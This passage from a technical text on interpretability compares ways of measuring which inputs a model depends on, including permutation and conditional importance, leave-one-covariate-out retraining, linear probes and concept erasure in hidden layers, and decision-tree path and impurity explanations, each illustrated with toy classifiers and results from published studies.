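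Training does not determine how a model labels the two impossible combinations, so a classifier that is right about all of the test classifier's data can label them in any of four ways. Its accuracy after a shuffle of x1 is 50%, plus 25 points if it labels (−1, +1) positive, plus 25 points if it labels (+1, −1) negative. The tree does neither, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The network does one of the two and falls to 75%. A tree that splits on x2 instead does both and stays at 100%. These three classifiers therefore give x1 an importance of 50, 25 and 0 points, although all are perfect on the data and differ only in how they label the impossible combinations.

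Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on simulated data with a known right answer. The target was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Inputs x1 to x5 each had a weight of 1. Inputs x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. In random forests and small neural networks, shuffling ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Without the correlation, the rankings were correct. Linear models ranked the inputs correctly with or without the correlation.

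They attribute this to extrapolation, meaning prediction far from any training case. In a region with no training cases, a forest's prediction comes from whichever distant cases its splits group with that region, while a neural network's predictions become erratic. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data where only one of two correlated inputs mattered, the networks' predictions differed much more away from the data than near it. The later journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), with Zhou as a third author, recommends measuring how performance changes when the input's effect is muted more directly.

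Extrapolation can distort these measurements badly. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston Housing data, where it explained about 92% of the variance in test prices. Shuffling ZN, a column about residential zoning, raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price for every house would give an error of about 84, so the model with one scrambled column did far worse than a model with no inputs. Marginal SHAP has the same weakness. It gave the property tax column a value of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6.0, and one of the artificial houses used to compute that value had a predicted price of about −1,000. Extrapolation had much less effect on a random forest trained on the same data.

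The reply is that the function really does return those values, as Janzing and colleagues argued for attributions. The housing regression contains large terms in ZN that other terms happen to cancel on real houses, so a data-entry error in ZN could produce an absurd valuation. Hooker and Mentch's own linear models also support the reply. Their paper proves that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance under squared error is 2·w_j² times the variance of the input, whatever the correlations. For a weight of 1 and an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 2 · 1/12, or about 0.167.

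Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this simulation and take 0.033 as the ground truth for x1 and x2 at a correlation of 0.9, so by their standard a linear model's 0.167 is inflated. But 0.167 correctly measures how strongly the function responds to x1, while 0.033 measures what x1 contributes beyond the other inputs. The neural networks in their simulation, which explained about 99% of the variance, also stayed near 0.167, unlike Hooker and Mentch's networks. Perhaps networks that fit a linear function this closely also extrapolate it well.

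A loss of accuracy after shuffling an input is good evidence that the model uses that input. But when inputs are strongly correlated, the size of the loss is a poor guide to how much the input matters in ordinary use, because much of the loss may come from combinations of values that never occur.

### Shuffling within the limits set by the other inputs

Conditional permutation importance avoids most impossible cases by drawing the new value of x_j from its distribution given the other inputs. The new value stays correlated with the other inputs but carries no information about the label beyond what they provide. In the pregnancy example, men would swap values only with other men.

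Analysts need a model of x_j to do this. One method predicts x_j from the other inputs, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this still produced some points outside the range of the data. They instead convert each column to ranks, convert the ranks to the corresponding values of a normal distribution, predict and shuffle on that scale, and then convert back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the converted columns are jointly normal, which is to say that a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between inputs.

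This reduced ZN's importance from 220 to about 0.72. An alternative that used knockoffs (artificial columns built to copy the correlations of the real ones) reduced it only to 54. Both procedures are meant to estimate the same quantity on the same regression, so the 75-fold gap suggests that the result can depend heavily on the sampler.

In the test classifier, x2 determines x1, so shuffling x1 conditional on x2 changes nothing, and the network and the tree both stay at 100% accuracy. The conditional importance of x1 is therefore zero, even though the tree uses only x1. This makes conditional importance the wrong tool for finding out which inputs a model uses. It measures whether an input carries information about the label once the other inputs are known, which is a version of the third question about dependence.

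Relative feature importance, which König and colleagues proposed in 2021, lies between free and conditional shuffling. It shuffles an input while preserving its dependence on only a chosen set of other inputs. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for these methods, treats free shuffling as the special case where the chosen set is empty and conditional shuffling as the one where it contains every other input. A doctor could use relative feature importance to ask whether a costly blood test adds anything to two cheap ones. In the test network, shuffling x1 gives 75% accuracy when x3 is held fixed and 100% when x2 is held fixed.

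### Retraining without the input

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) deletes column j, trains a new model f₋ⱼ with the same algorithm and settings, and compares the two models on the same test cases:

LOCO_j = (1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, f₋ⱼ(x_i without x_j)) − (1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, f(x_i))

Both models run only on real cases, so no impossible ones arise. If we delete x1 from the test classifier's data, a new network can learn the score 2·x2 and a new tree can split on x2, and both are still right every time. The same is true if we delete x2 instead, because the new models can use x1. If we delete both, only the coin toss x3 remains, and accuracy falls to 50%.

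LOCO gives little information about the original model because that model appears only in the formula's second average, which is the same for every input. The differences between inputs, and so their ranking, come from the retrained models. A network that uses both x1 and x2, one that uses only x1 and one that uses only x2 all get the same LOCO results if the same algorithm trains their replacements. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter of the textbook that also contains *Methods Overview*, therefore sets this method apart from the others in the book, most of which need no retraining.

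Correlation between inputs has the opposite effect on LOCO to its effect on shuffling. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives both effects for linear regression: shuffling an input inflates the error according to its coefficient, even if other inputs carry the same information, while LOCO rates such an input as unimportant however large its coefficient. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that two perfectly correlated inputs both get a LOCO of zero, even if they predict the outcome very well.

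Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling a column before retraining, which makes the input useless but keeps the number of inputs the same, so that the two models are easier to compare. In their simulation, this method ranked the inputs in the same order as LOCO and conditional permutation did. On data about hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in a trained random forest but low when they retrained the forest after the shuffle, presumably because the other 13 columns held much of the same information.

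Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue against distinguishing too sharply between retraining and conditional shuffling. They show that LOCO equals exactly half the conditional permutation importance under squared error and with the best possible predictors. Both measure the average squared gap between the best prediction with x_j and the best prediction without it, but conditional shuffling compares two random draws of x_j, which doubles the variation. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports the same equivalence.

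This is a good reason to treat the two methods as competing estimates of the same fact about the data. It doesn't make LOCO informative about a particular network, because a real network may be far from the best possible predictor. If a network didn't learn to use an informative input, conditionally shuffling that input won't change the network's predictions, even if a better-trained model could have used it to predict more accurately.

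Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by retraining the model without the inputs the method ranks highest. In both the training and test data, the analyst ranks each case's inputs by attribution and replaces the top-ranked share with an uninformative value, such as the mean. The analyst then trains a new model on the altered data, records its accuracy, and repeats the process with larger shares to produce a curve. Accuracy should fall faster with a good ranking than with a random one.

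For the test network, a correct ranking puts x1 and x2 above x3. Removing the top input leaves accuracy at 100%, and removing the top two lowers it to 50%. For the tree, the ranking x1, x3, x2 is also correct, because the tree ignores both x3 and x2. But removing x1 and x3 leaves x2, from which a new tree recovers every label. ROAR therefore gives this faithful ranking a worse grade than x2, x1, x3, which puts an input the tree ignores first, because ROAR measures whether a ranking finds the information in the data. A new model can also learn from which inputs were removed. If an attribution method removes x1 from positive cases and x2 from negative ones, the position of the filled-in 0 reveals the label. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, class ROAR as a fitted comparison for this kind of reason and prefer to rebuild the model's predictions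 from the explanation without training anything.

### Inputs that matter only together

Joint removal applies any of these procedures to a group of inputs together. If we shuffle x1 and x2 with the same reordering, which keeps each pair intact, every case gets a pair that occurs in the data but is unrelated to its label, and both the network and the tree are right half the time. The network's accuracy is also 50% if we shuffle the columns separately. Both inputs are then +1 in a quarter of the cases, so the network correctly classifies a quarter of the positive cases and three quarters of the negative ones.

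| Procedure | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 100% | 100% |
| x1 set to its mean | 100% | 50% |
| x1 shuffled | 75% | 50% |
| x2 shuffled | 75% | 100% |
| x1 shuffled conditionally on x2 | 100% | 100% |
| x1 and x2 shuffled together | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained without x1 | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained without x1 and x2 | 50% | 50% |

The inputs x1 and x2 are substitutes, so retraining after dropping only one of them doesn't show that the model needs at least one. This matters when people use LOCO to decide which columns to discard. In the textbook chapter's example, a random forest that predicts the sex of penguins, the LOCO results suggest that species and flipper length are each safe to remove. Each result applies only to removing that one column, so finding out whether both can be removed requires training a model without both.

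Other inputs are complements, like the two coin tosses whose label is positive when they differ. If a classifier always gets that label right, shuffling one toss makes its answer independent of the label, so accuracy drops to 50%. Retraining without that toss also gives 50%. Removal therefore reveals a dependence that training a model on one toss alone would not. Ewald and colleagues use this example to show that permutation importance can be positive for an input that is uninformative on its own. If the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to each of its answers, its cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident errors without limit, becomes infinite after the shuffle.

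Importances of single inputs therefore don't add up to the importance of the group. Shuffling either toss alone lowers accuracy by 50 points, and shuffling both together also lowers it by 50. With retraining, accuracy falls by 0 points for x1 or x2 alone and by 50 for both together. Hooker and Mentch call joint removal the most reliable diagnostic they know for correlated inputs. They note that even in a linear model, the joint figure can't be recovered from any single-input measure in their study.

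Testing every group is rarely feasible. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, not counting larger groups. Removing clusters of strongly correlated columns is a reasonable compromise that catches most substitutes. It can miss complements, which need not be correlated, but these usually show up when the analyst shuffles inputs one at a time.

### How uncertain the numbers are

The result of a single shuffle depends on chance. With 100 test cases, half of them positive, the test network's accuracy after a shuffle of x1 has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so most shuffles give an accuracy between 70% and 80%. Averaging over many shuffles removes this noise but not the noise from having only 100 cases. To estimate the remaining noise, analysts compute the change in loss for each case and use the spread of those changes to calculate a standard error for the average change.

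Neither step accounts for how the result could change if the network were retrained. An interval for one fixed network describes only that network, and another network trained on a fresh sample may use the inputs differently. Ewald and colleagues describe training the model on many resampled versions of the data and computing the importance each time on the cases left out. The resampled training sets overlap, so the results are too similar to each other, and the interval will be too narrow unless it is corrected. The *xplainfi* package warns users who run fewer than 10 such rounds. This noise affects LOCO most, because LOCO compares two separately trained models. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by averaging several models' predictions before computing the importance.

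It is hard to test whether an input's importance is zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for permutation importance. An ordinary t-test produces too many false positives when inputs are highly correlated, because the usual normal approximation fails for an irrelevant input. LOCO and conditional importance have valid tests. One version of LOCO evaluates the two models on separate parts of the data, but this increases the variance so much that it detects far fewer relevant inputs. An alternative is a simple test, such as the sign test, that compares each case's loss with and without the input. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) offers another test with guarantees for finite samples. Even with a valid test, testing 20 irrelevant inputs at the 5% level produces one false positive on average, so the threshold needs to account for the number of inputs.

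### Which result supports which conclusion

Ewald and colleagues (2024) worked out what each measure implies about the data, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2025) revisited that question. The table combines their results with what the measures show about the model itself.

| Result for input j | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling lowers accuracy | The trained model uses the input | Whether the input carries any information about the label |
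| Shuffling never changes the score | The model does not use the input | Whether the input is informative |
| Conditional shuffling lowers accuracy | The model uses the input, which is informative given the others | Whether the sampler was good enough |
| Conditional shuffling changes nothing | With a near-optimal model, the input adds nothing to the others | Whether the model uses the input |
| Retraining without the input lowers accuracy | With near-optimal models, the input is informative given the others | How the original model uses it |
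| Retraining without the input costs nothing | This learning algorithm can do without the input | Whether the original model uses it |
| A model trained on the input alone beats guessing | The input is informative on its own | Whether it adds anything to the others |

The two groups disagree about what can be learned about the data from permutation importance. Ewald and colleagues consider it unsuitable for finding out whether an input is informative given the others. They argue that it shows whether an input is informative on its own only under strict independence conditions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the best possible predictor ignores any input that adds nothing to the rest, so shuffling such an input in a well-trained model should have no effect. A positive importance should then mean that the input adds something. In their simulation, with ten inputs and correlations of up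 to 0.6, an irrelevant but correlated input had a permutation importance of about zero.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues' argument assumes that no input is an exact function of the others, and they advise filtering out repeated inputs first. The test classifier breaks this assumption, and shuffling x1 lowers the network's score by 25 points although x1 adds no information beyond x2. Near-copies can also break the conclusion in practice, as they did in the linear model of Ewald and colleagues that subtracted one irrelevant column from its near-copy. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also dispute the claim that permutation importance can reward inputs that are merely correlated with useful ones. They cite the bicycle data, where shuffling the year had no effect on their model, but one dataset cannot show that this never happens. Their reading seems safe for a well-trained model with moderately correlated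 inputs, but not when two columns nearly duplicate each other.

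## Probing hidden layers for traces of an input

Attribution and removal relate a network's inputs to its output without examining the layers in between. Analysts examine those layers with a probe, a small model trained to predict a given quantity, such as the value of one input, from a hidden layer's activations. If the probe can predict an input's value, the layer contains information about that input, but the network's output may still not depend on it.

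### Building a probe

The analyst runs the trained network on many cases, records the activations h of one hidden layer, and pairs each h with the input's value in that case. The analyst then trains a probe to predict that value from h on some of the cases, keeping the network's weights fixed, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes of the form softmax(W·h + b), where W and b are learned and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a numerical input, the probe can be a linear regression.

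A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can recover. A probe with its own hidden layer can also detect information encoded nonlinearly, but it may learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk on the language model ELMo. The real task was to name each word's part of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its 0.1-point gain on the real task may come from its greater capacity. Cutting the hidden units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% but the real score by only 0.1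 points.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task only memorises, so the control task is an odd comparison for a task that needs more than memory. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against the probe's complexity, because a probe can easily do well on either one alone. For a single input, reporting one linear and one small non-linear probe is probably enough.

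A control should test for the shortcut that the probe could take. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run recovers the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. In a table whose rows rarely repeat, memorising them does not help a probe on new cases. The more likely shortcut is to infer the input from the other inputs, so a good control is a second probe that receives only those other inputs.

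An untrained copy of the network is another useful baseline for probe accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error in naming the digit fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that probes could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence about training only if it exceeds the accuracy on the untrained network.

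Probing every layer takes little compute, but how the layers compare depends on the measure. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

### Present in the layer, unused by the output

In the test classifier, the rule x3 = 2·h3 − 1 recovers x3 from the hidden layer in every case, but h3 has a weight of zero in the score. A linear probe also recovers x1 as (h1 − h2)/2, and the same formula gives x2 because x2 always equals x1.

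| Input | Probe on the hidden layer | Probe on the score | Probe on the other inputs | Does changing the input change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| x2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| x3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | no |

Suppose that h1 is max(0, 2·x1) and h2 is max(0, −2·x1). The activations on the data are the same as before, so probes still recover x2 every time, although the network no longer uses x2. They can do this because x2 is predictable from x1 alone, as the fourth column shows. The other inputs don't help predict x3, so the hidden layer must contain a trace of x3 itself.

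*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines the difference formally. A layer encodes a quantity if the two share any information. The quantity is decodable if some probe from a chosen family predicts it with an error below a chosen tolerance. The classifier uses the quantity if forcing it to another value changes the predictions. An encoded quantity may not be decodable, since a layer that holds only the square of a number encodes the number but not its sign. The classifier may also ignore a decodable quantity, as it does with x3.

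Early layers usually keep most inputs because they have enough units to represent them. If a layer has at least as many units as inputs, and independent weights, it loses information only when the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Extra units can prevent this loss. For example, max(0, x) alone loses the negative values of x, but max(0, x) and max(0, −x) together determine x exactly. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) characterises the layers whose inputs can be recovered exactly. The test classifier's hidden layer is not one of them, because it maps both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) to h1 = h2 = 0.

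Although a layer cannot add information about the input, Alain and Bengio found that probes were better at naming the object in a photograph when applied deeper in the image classifier ResNet-50. Their error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Deeper layers make the class easier to recover but can discard other details. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, counted the patterns of active and inactive units in ReLU networks with 100 units per layer. In the first layer, nearly all of the 55,000 training images had a unique pattern. In the last layers of the deeper networks, the images of a class shared one or two patterns. These counts understate how much information late layers keep, since two images with the same pattern can still have different activations.

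### Decodable without being needed, and the reverse

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether trained networks keep information that their task does not require. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe then recovered the tense of new sentences from this network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same type trained on equally many ordinary sentences and 50% for chance. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, both accuracies were about 63%.

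Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to tell whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect the letter far more often than chance. Smaller networks kept less of this noise and did the main task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why larger networks keep it.

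More recent work has found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects the network's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which keeps separate activations for each patch of an image, to count up to ten objects. They then copied activations from one image's run into another's, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying these activations into another run didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The middle layers may hold the count in a form that a linear probe on one patch can't read, so the low accuracy there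 doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Removing the probed direction

An analyst can test whether the output depends on the information a probe detects by editing the activations along the probed direction and running the rest of the network on the edited activations. For a two-valued input, mean projection uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction and sets every case to the same value along it.

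For x3 in the test classifier, this direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing it sets h3 to 0.5 in every case, and the score stays at 2 or −2. For x1, the direction is (2, −2, 0). Removing it sets h1 and h2 to 1, so the score is always 0 and accuracy falls to 50%. More than nine times in ten, removing a random direction would leave every answer right, so the damage is specific to x1's direction. But x2 has the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network uses x1, x2 or both. Changing x1 and x2 separately in the data can show this.

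Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and continued until no probe did much better than guessing the most common label. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, but removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could identify with 90% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word prediction accuracy, though six are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

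The repeated removal took out 585 directions for parts of speech from a layer with 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the results gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection needed to remove only 45 directions for parts of speech and left word prediction at 65%, against 94% after removing 45 random directions. LEACE, a more exact method, left it at 71%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but the loss is 23 to 29 points instead of 82. Even this may overstate the effect, because a random direction probably carries much less of the variation between cases than a difference between group averages does.

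Correlated inputs can make a probe unreliable, even with more exact methods. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for one property can rely partly on features of another, even if the first property's features suffice for perfect accuracy. Removing the direction the probe learned then damages a classifier that never used the probed property.

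The test classifier shows the same effect if x3 agrees with x1 in three quarters of the cases instead of half. The direction for x3 becomes (1, −1, 1), and mean projection changes the score from 2·x1 to (2·x1 − x3)/3. All labels are still right, but the score now depends on x3. LEACE changes the activations less and gives 2·x1 − x3. No such method can leave the score unchanged, because the original score correlates with x3 and the edited layer must not correlate with it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a method that keeps the layer's covariance with the task's label. This can protect accuracy, but it still changes the score. A better remedy is to estimate the direction on a subsample in which x1 and x3 are independent.

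Removal can also leave too much behind. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average activations. But the network's later layers are not linear. If an activation is 0 in one group and equally often −1 or +1 in the other, both averages are 0, but a ReLU layer can compute the absolute value and separate the groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. If one group has the value +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, while the other always has 0, the averages are equal, but a random member of the first group ranks higher 90% of the time.

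Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both faults with separate probes. Completeness is 1 if the edit fully changes the target property, and selectivity (here in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's) is 1 if it leaves another property untouched. In BERT's last layer, the repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that uses the same probes to push activations to the property's opposite value scored 1.00 and 0.72. No method was reliable in every layer. The property was whether a noun is singular or plural, and no English sentence has a noun that is neither, so after removal the measuring probes were applied to activations unlike any in their training data. Canby and colleagues think this may explain the low completeness of removal. Shuffling has the same problem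 when it produces impossible inputs, which is a good reason to set a property to another real value where possible.

If an edit has no effect, the analyst also needs evidence that it could have had one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a language model's activations along a probe's gradient. In a planned test, steering at the position where the model gives its answer changed none of 400 answers. The paper therefore draws no conclusion from the steering about whether the model uses the probed information.

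A direction that affects the output can still be a poor guide to the features behind the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma 2 to answer falsely and split its activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that best matched a truth probe's weights, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

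### When to probe for a raw input

Probing is unnecessary if the only question is whether the output depends on a raw input. Changing the input and checking whether the output changes is a more direct test, and an early layer will contain nearly every input whether or not the output depends on it.

Probing is more useful for finding the layer at which a network stops carrying information about an input. The analyst trains the same kind of probe on each layer and looks for the point where its accuracy falls to that of a probe trained on the other inputs alone. For x3 in the test classifier, this happens between the hidden layer and the score. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer, so the probe has to receive everything that passes on to the later layers.

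A network can depend on an input even when a probe fails to find it. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, and *LEACE* assumes that a network uses a concept only if the output contains information about that concept. The two coin tosses are a counterexample, because a network that computes whether they differ uses both, but its score carries no information about either toss alone. Giving the probe the other inputs along with the layer solves this problem, because the first toss can be worked out from the score and the second toss together, but not from the second toss alone.

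Probes can also look for quantities that are not inputs, such as an applicant's sex when a bank's network has no column for it. Because there is no column to change, testing whether the network uses sex requires an intervention on the hidden layer. The probed direction may also include legitimate information, such as income, from columns that act as proxies for sex, so a drop in accuracy after removing that direction would be weak evidence that the network uses sex.

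## Reading the inputs off a decision tree

Anyone can see the tests in a decision tree, so finding out which inputs it depends on looks much easier than for a network. Analysts list the inputs that appear in the tree, follow the path of a single case, add up how much each input's splits help to separate the classes (impurity importance), or compute Shapley values with the TreeSHAP algorithm. Each of these four methods can give a wrong impression, often because of how the training algorithm chose the splits.

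### How a training algorithm grows a tree

Most algorithms are greedy, which means that they choose the best split available at the moment and never revisit it. Starting with all the training cases, the algorithm tries every input and every threshold, keeps the split that separates the classes best, and divides the cases between two branches. It then repeats the search within each branch, and stops when a branch contains only one class or reaches a limit on depth or size. CART, the 1984 method that scikit-learn's trees follow, usually measures how mixed a group of cases is by its Gini impurity:

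G = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

Here p_k is the share of the group that belongs to class k. G is the probability that two random draws from the group belong to different classes. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 1/2 for an even mix of two. If a split sends n_L of n cases to the left and n_R to the right, it reduces the impurity by

ΔG = G − (n_L/n)·G_L − (n_R/n)·G_R

and the algorithm picks the split with the largest ΔG.

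In the test classifier's data, half the cases are positive, so G starts at 1/2. Splitting on either x1 or x2 produces two pure leaves and reduces G by 1/2, while splitting on x3 reduces it by 0. Since x1 and x2 tie, the software picks one at random or by column order. The test tree splits on x1, but a tree that splits on x2 would be just as good. Such ties also occur in real data. In the iris data, petal length and petal width each separate the first species perfectly from the other two.

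Greedy splitting can also miss inputs that matter only together. For example, if a and b are fair coin tosses and the label is positive when exactly one lands heads, neither toss is informative on its own, so splitting on either one reduces the impurity by 0. An algorithm that splits only when impurity falls stops here and gets half the cases wrong. If it splits anyway, the coins rank no higher than a column of noise. In a real sample, chance makes most of the reductions slightly positive, and a noise column with many possible thresholds is more likely to give the largest reduction than a coin with only one.

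Splitting on one coin and then the other gives pure leaves, so an algorithm that looked two splits ahead would find this tree. Optimal-tree algorithms therefore compare whole trees, typically choosing the one that minimizes error plus a penalty for each leaf.

### Which inputs appear in the tree

An input that appears nowhere in a tree cannot affect the tree's output, although it may still be informative, as x2 is in the test classifier.

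An input can also appear in a tree without affecting the output. In the coin example, suppose the algorithm splits first on a two-valued noise input and then on a and b in both branches. The tree has eight leaves and is always right, but its two halves have the same output for any given a and b, so changing the noise input never changes the output.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) removes such inputs by converting a tree into a logical rule, an OR of ANDs, and simplifying it as far as possible. The paper proves that two trees get the same rule exactly when they give the same answer to every case. For the tree with the noise split, the rule is "a and not b, or b and not a", which does not contain the noise input.

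Simplifying one tree doesn't help with the choice among many trees that are about equally good. For four datasets, McTavish and colleagues listed every tree with at most three levels of tests whose score (training error plus 0.01 per leaf) was within 0.02 of the best. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 inputs, about 24,000 trees qualified, and these gave about 4,700 different rules. On a dataset about whether people accept a coupon, 666 trees gave 55 rules. The counts overstate how much the choice of inputs varies, because two rules that use the same input with different thresholds count as different. Even so, a single tree's inputs are only one of many defensible selections. Growing trees on resampled data and recording how often each input appears gives a better idea of which choices are stable.

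### The path of one case

The path a case takes through the tree can be read as an explanation, such as "refused because income is below 30,000 and the applicant has missed a payment". Changing only an input that is not on the path cannot change the answer, because the case would still reach the same leaf. But the path can also include inputs that don't matter for the case.

The simplest example is the label "a or b", which is positive when at least one of the two inputs is 1. A tree might test a first, answer "positive" if it is 1, and test b otherwise. When a = 0 and b = 1, the path includes both tests, but b = 1 makes the label positive whatever a is. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if some of its tests can be dropped and the rest still guarantee the answer.

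Their later paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), shows that better training cannot always prevent this. They prove that if the label is "at least one of m inputs is 1", every tree that is always right has a path to a positive leaf that tests all m inputs. Whichever input the tree tests first, a value of 1 leads straight to a positive leaf, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one input fewer. The last positive leaf therefore comes after m tests, and the first m − 1 are redundant because the last input being 1 is enough to settle the answer.

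Redundant paths are common in practice. In their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, ITI and a commercial one called Interpretable AI. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees, which they limited to six levels, and 46.9% in the ITI trees, which were often much deeper. The share varied widely between datasets. With Interpretable AI, it was 86% on a dataset of car evaluations and zero on a dataset of handwritten digits. Redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible combinations of inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. Real cases are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of real cases with a redundant path could be higher or lower.

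Optimal trees have the same problem. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from two optimal-tree algorithms, OSDT and GOSDT, on four datasets and found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One path tested five inputs when two were enough. Each of the 24 example trees they list from textbooks and other publications also has at least one redundant path.

McTavish and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion in experiments with missing data. They deleted each input value with a probability of one half and counted how many cases a small CART tree could still classify. Following the tree fails at the first missing value on the path. The simplified rule needs only enough values to determine the class, and it classified 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did, depending on the dataset.

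Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable, if interpretability means short explanations. This seems too strong, because redundant tests are easy to remove. Their algorithm drops one input from the path and checks whether a case that passes the remaining tests could reach a leaf with a different answer. If it could, the algorithm puts the input back, and either way it then tries the next one. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, so it makes sense to simplify a path before showing it to anyone.

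A simplified path still doesn't show what would happen if one input changed. In the "a or b" tree, the case a = 1, b = 1 follows a path with a single test, a = 1, which is not redundant. Yet changing a to 0 leaves the answer positive, because b is 1. The path gives conditions that guarantee the answer, but other conditions that it leaves out can guarantee it too.

### Impurity importance

Impurity importance ranks inputs for the whole tree. It adds up the impurity reductions from all splits on an input, weighting each split by the share of training cases that reach it:

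Imp_j = Σ_t (n_t/n)·ΔG_t

The sum runs over the splits t that use input j, n_t is the number of cases that reach the split, and n is the number of training cases. Software often rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The importances are then (1, 0, 0) for the test tree and (0, 1, 0) for the equally good tree that splits on x2. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) calls it masking when one input in a related group gets the importance of the whole group.

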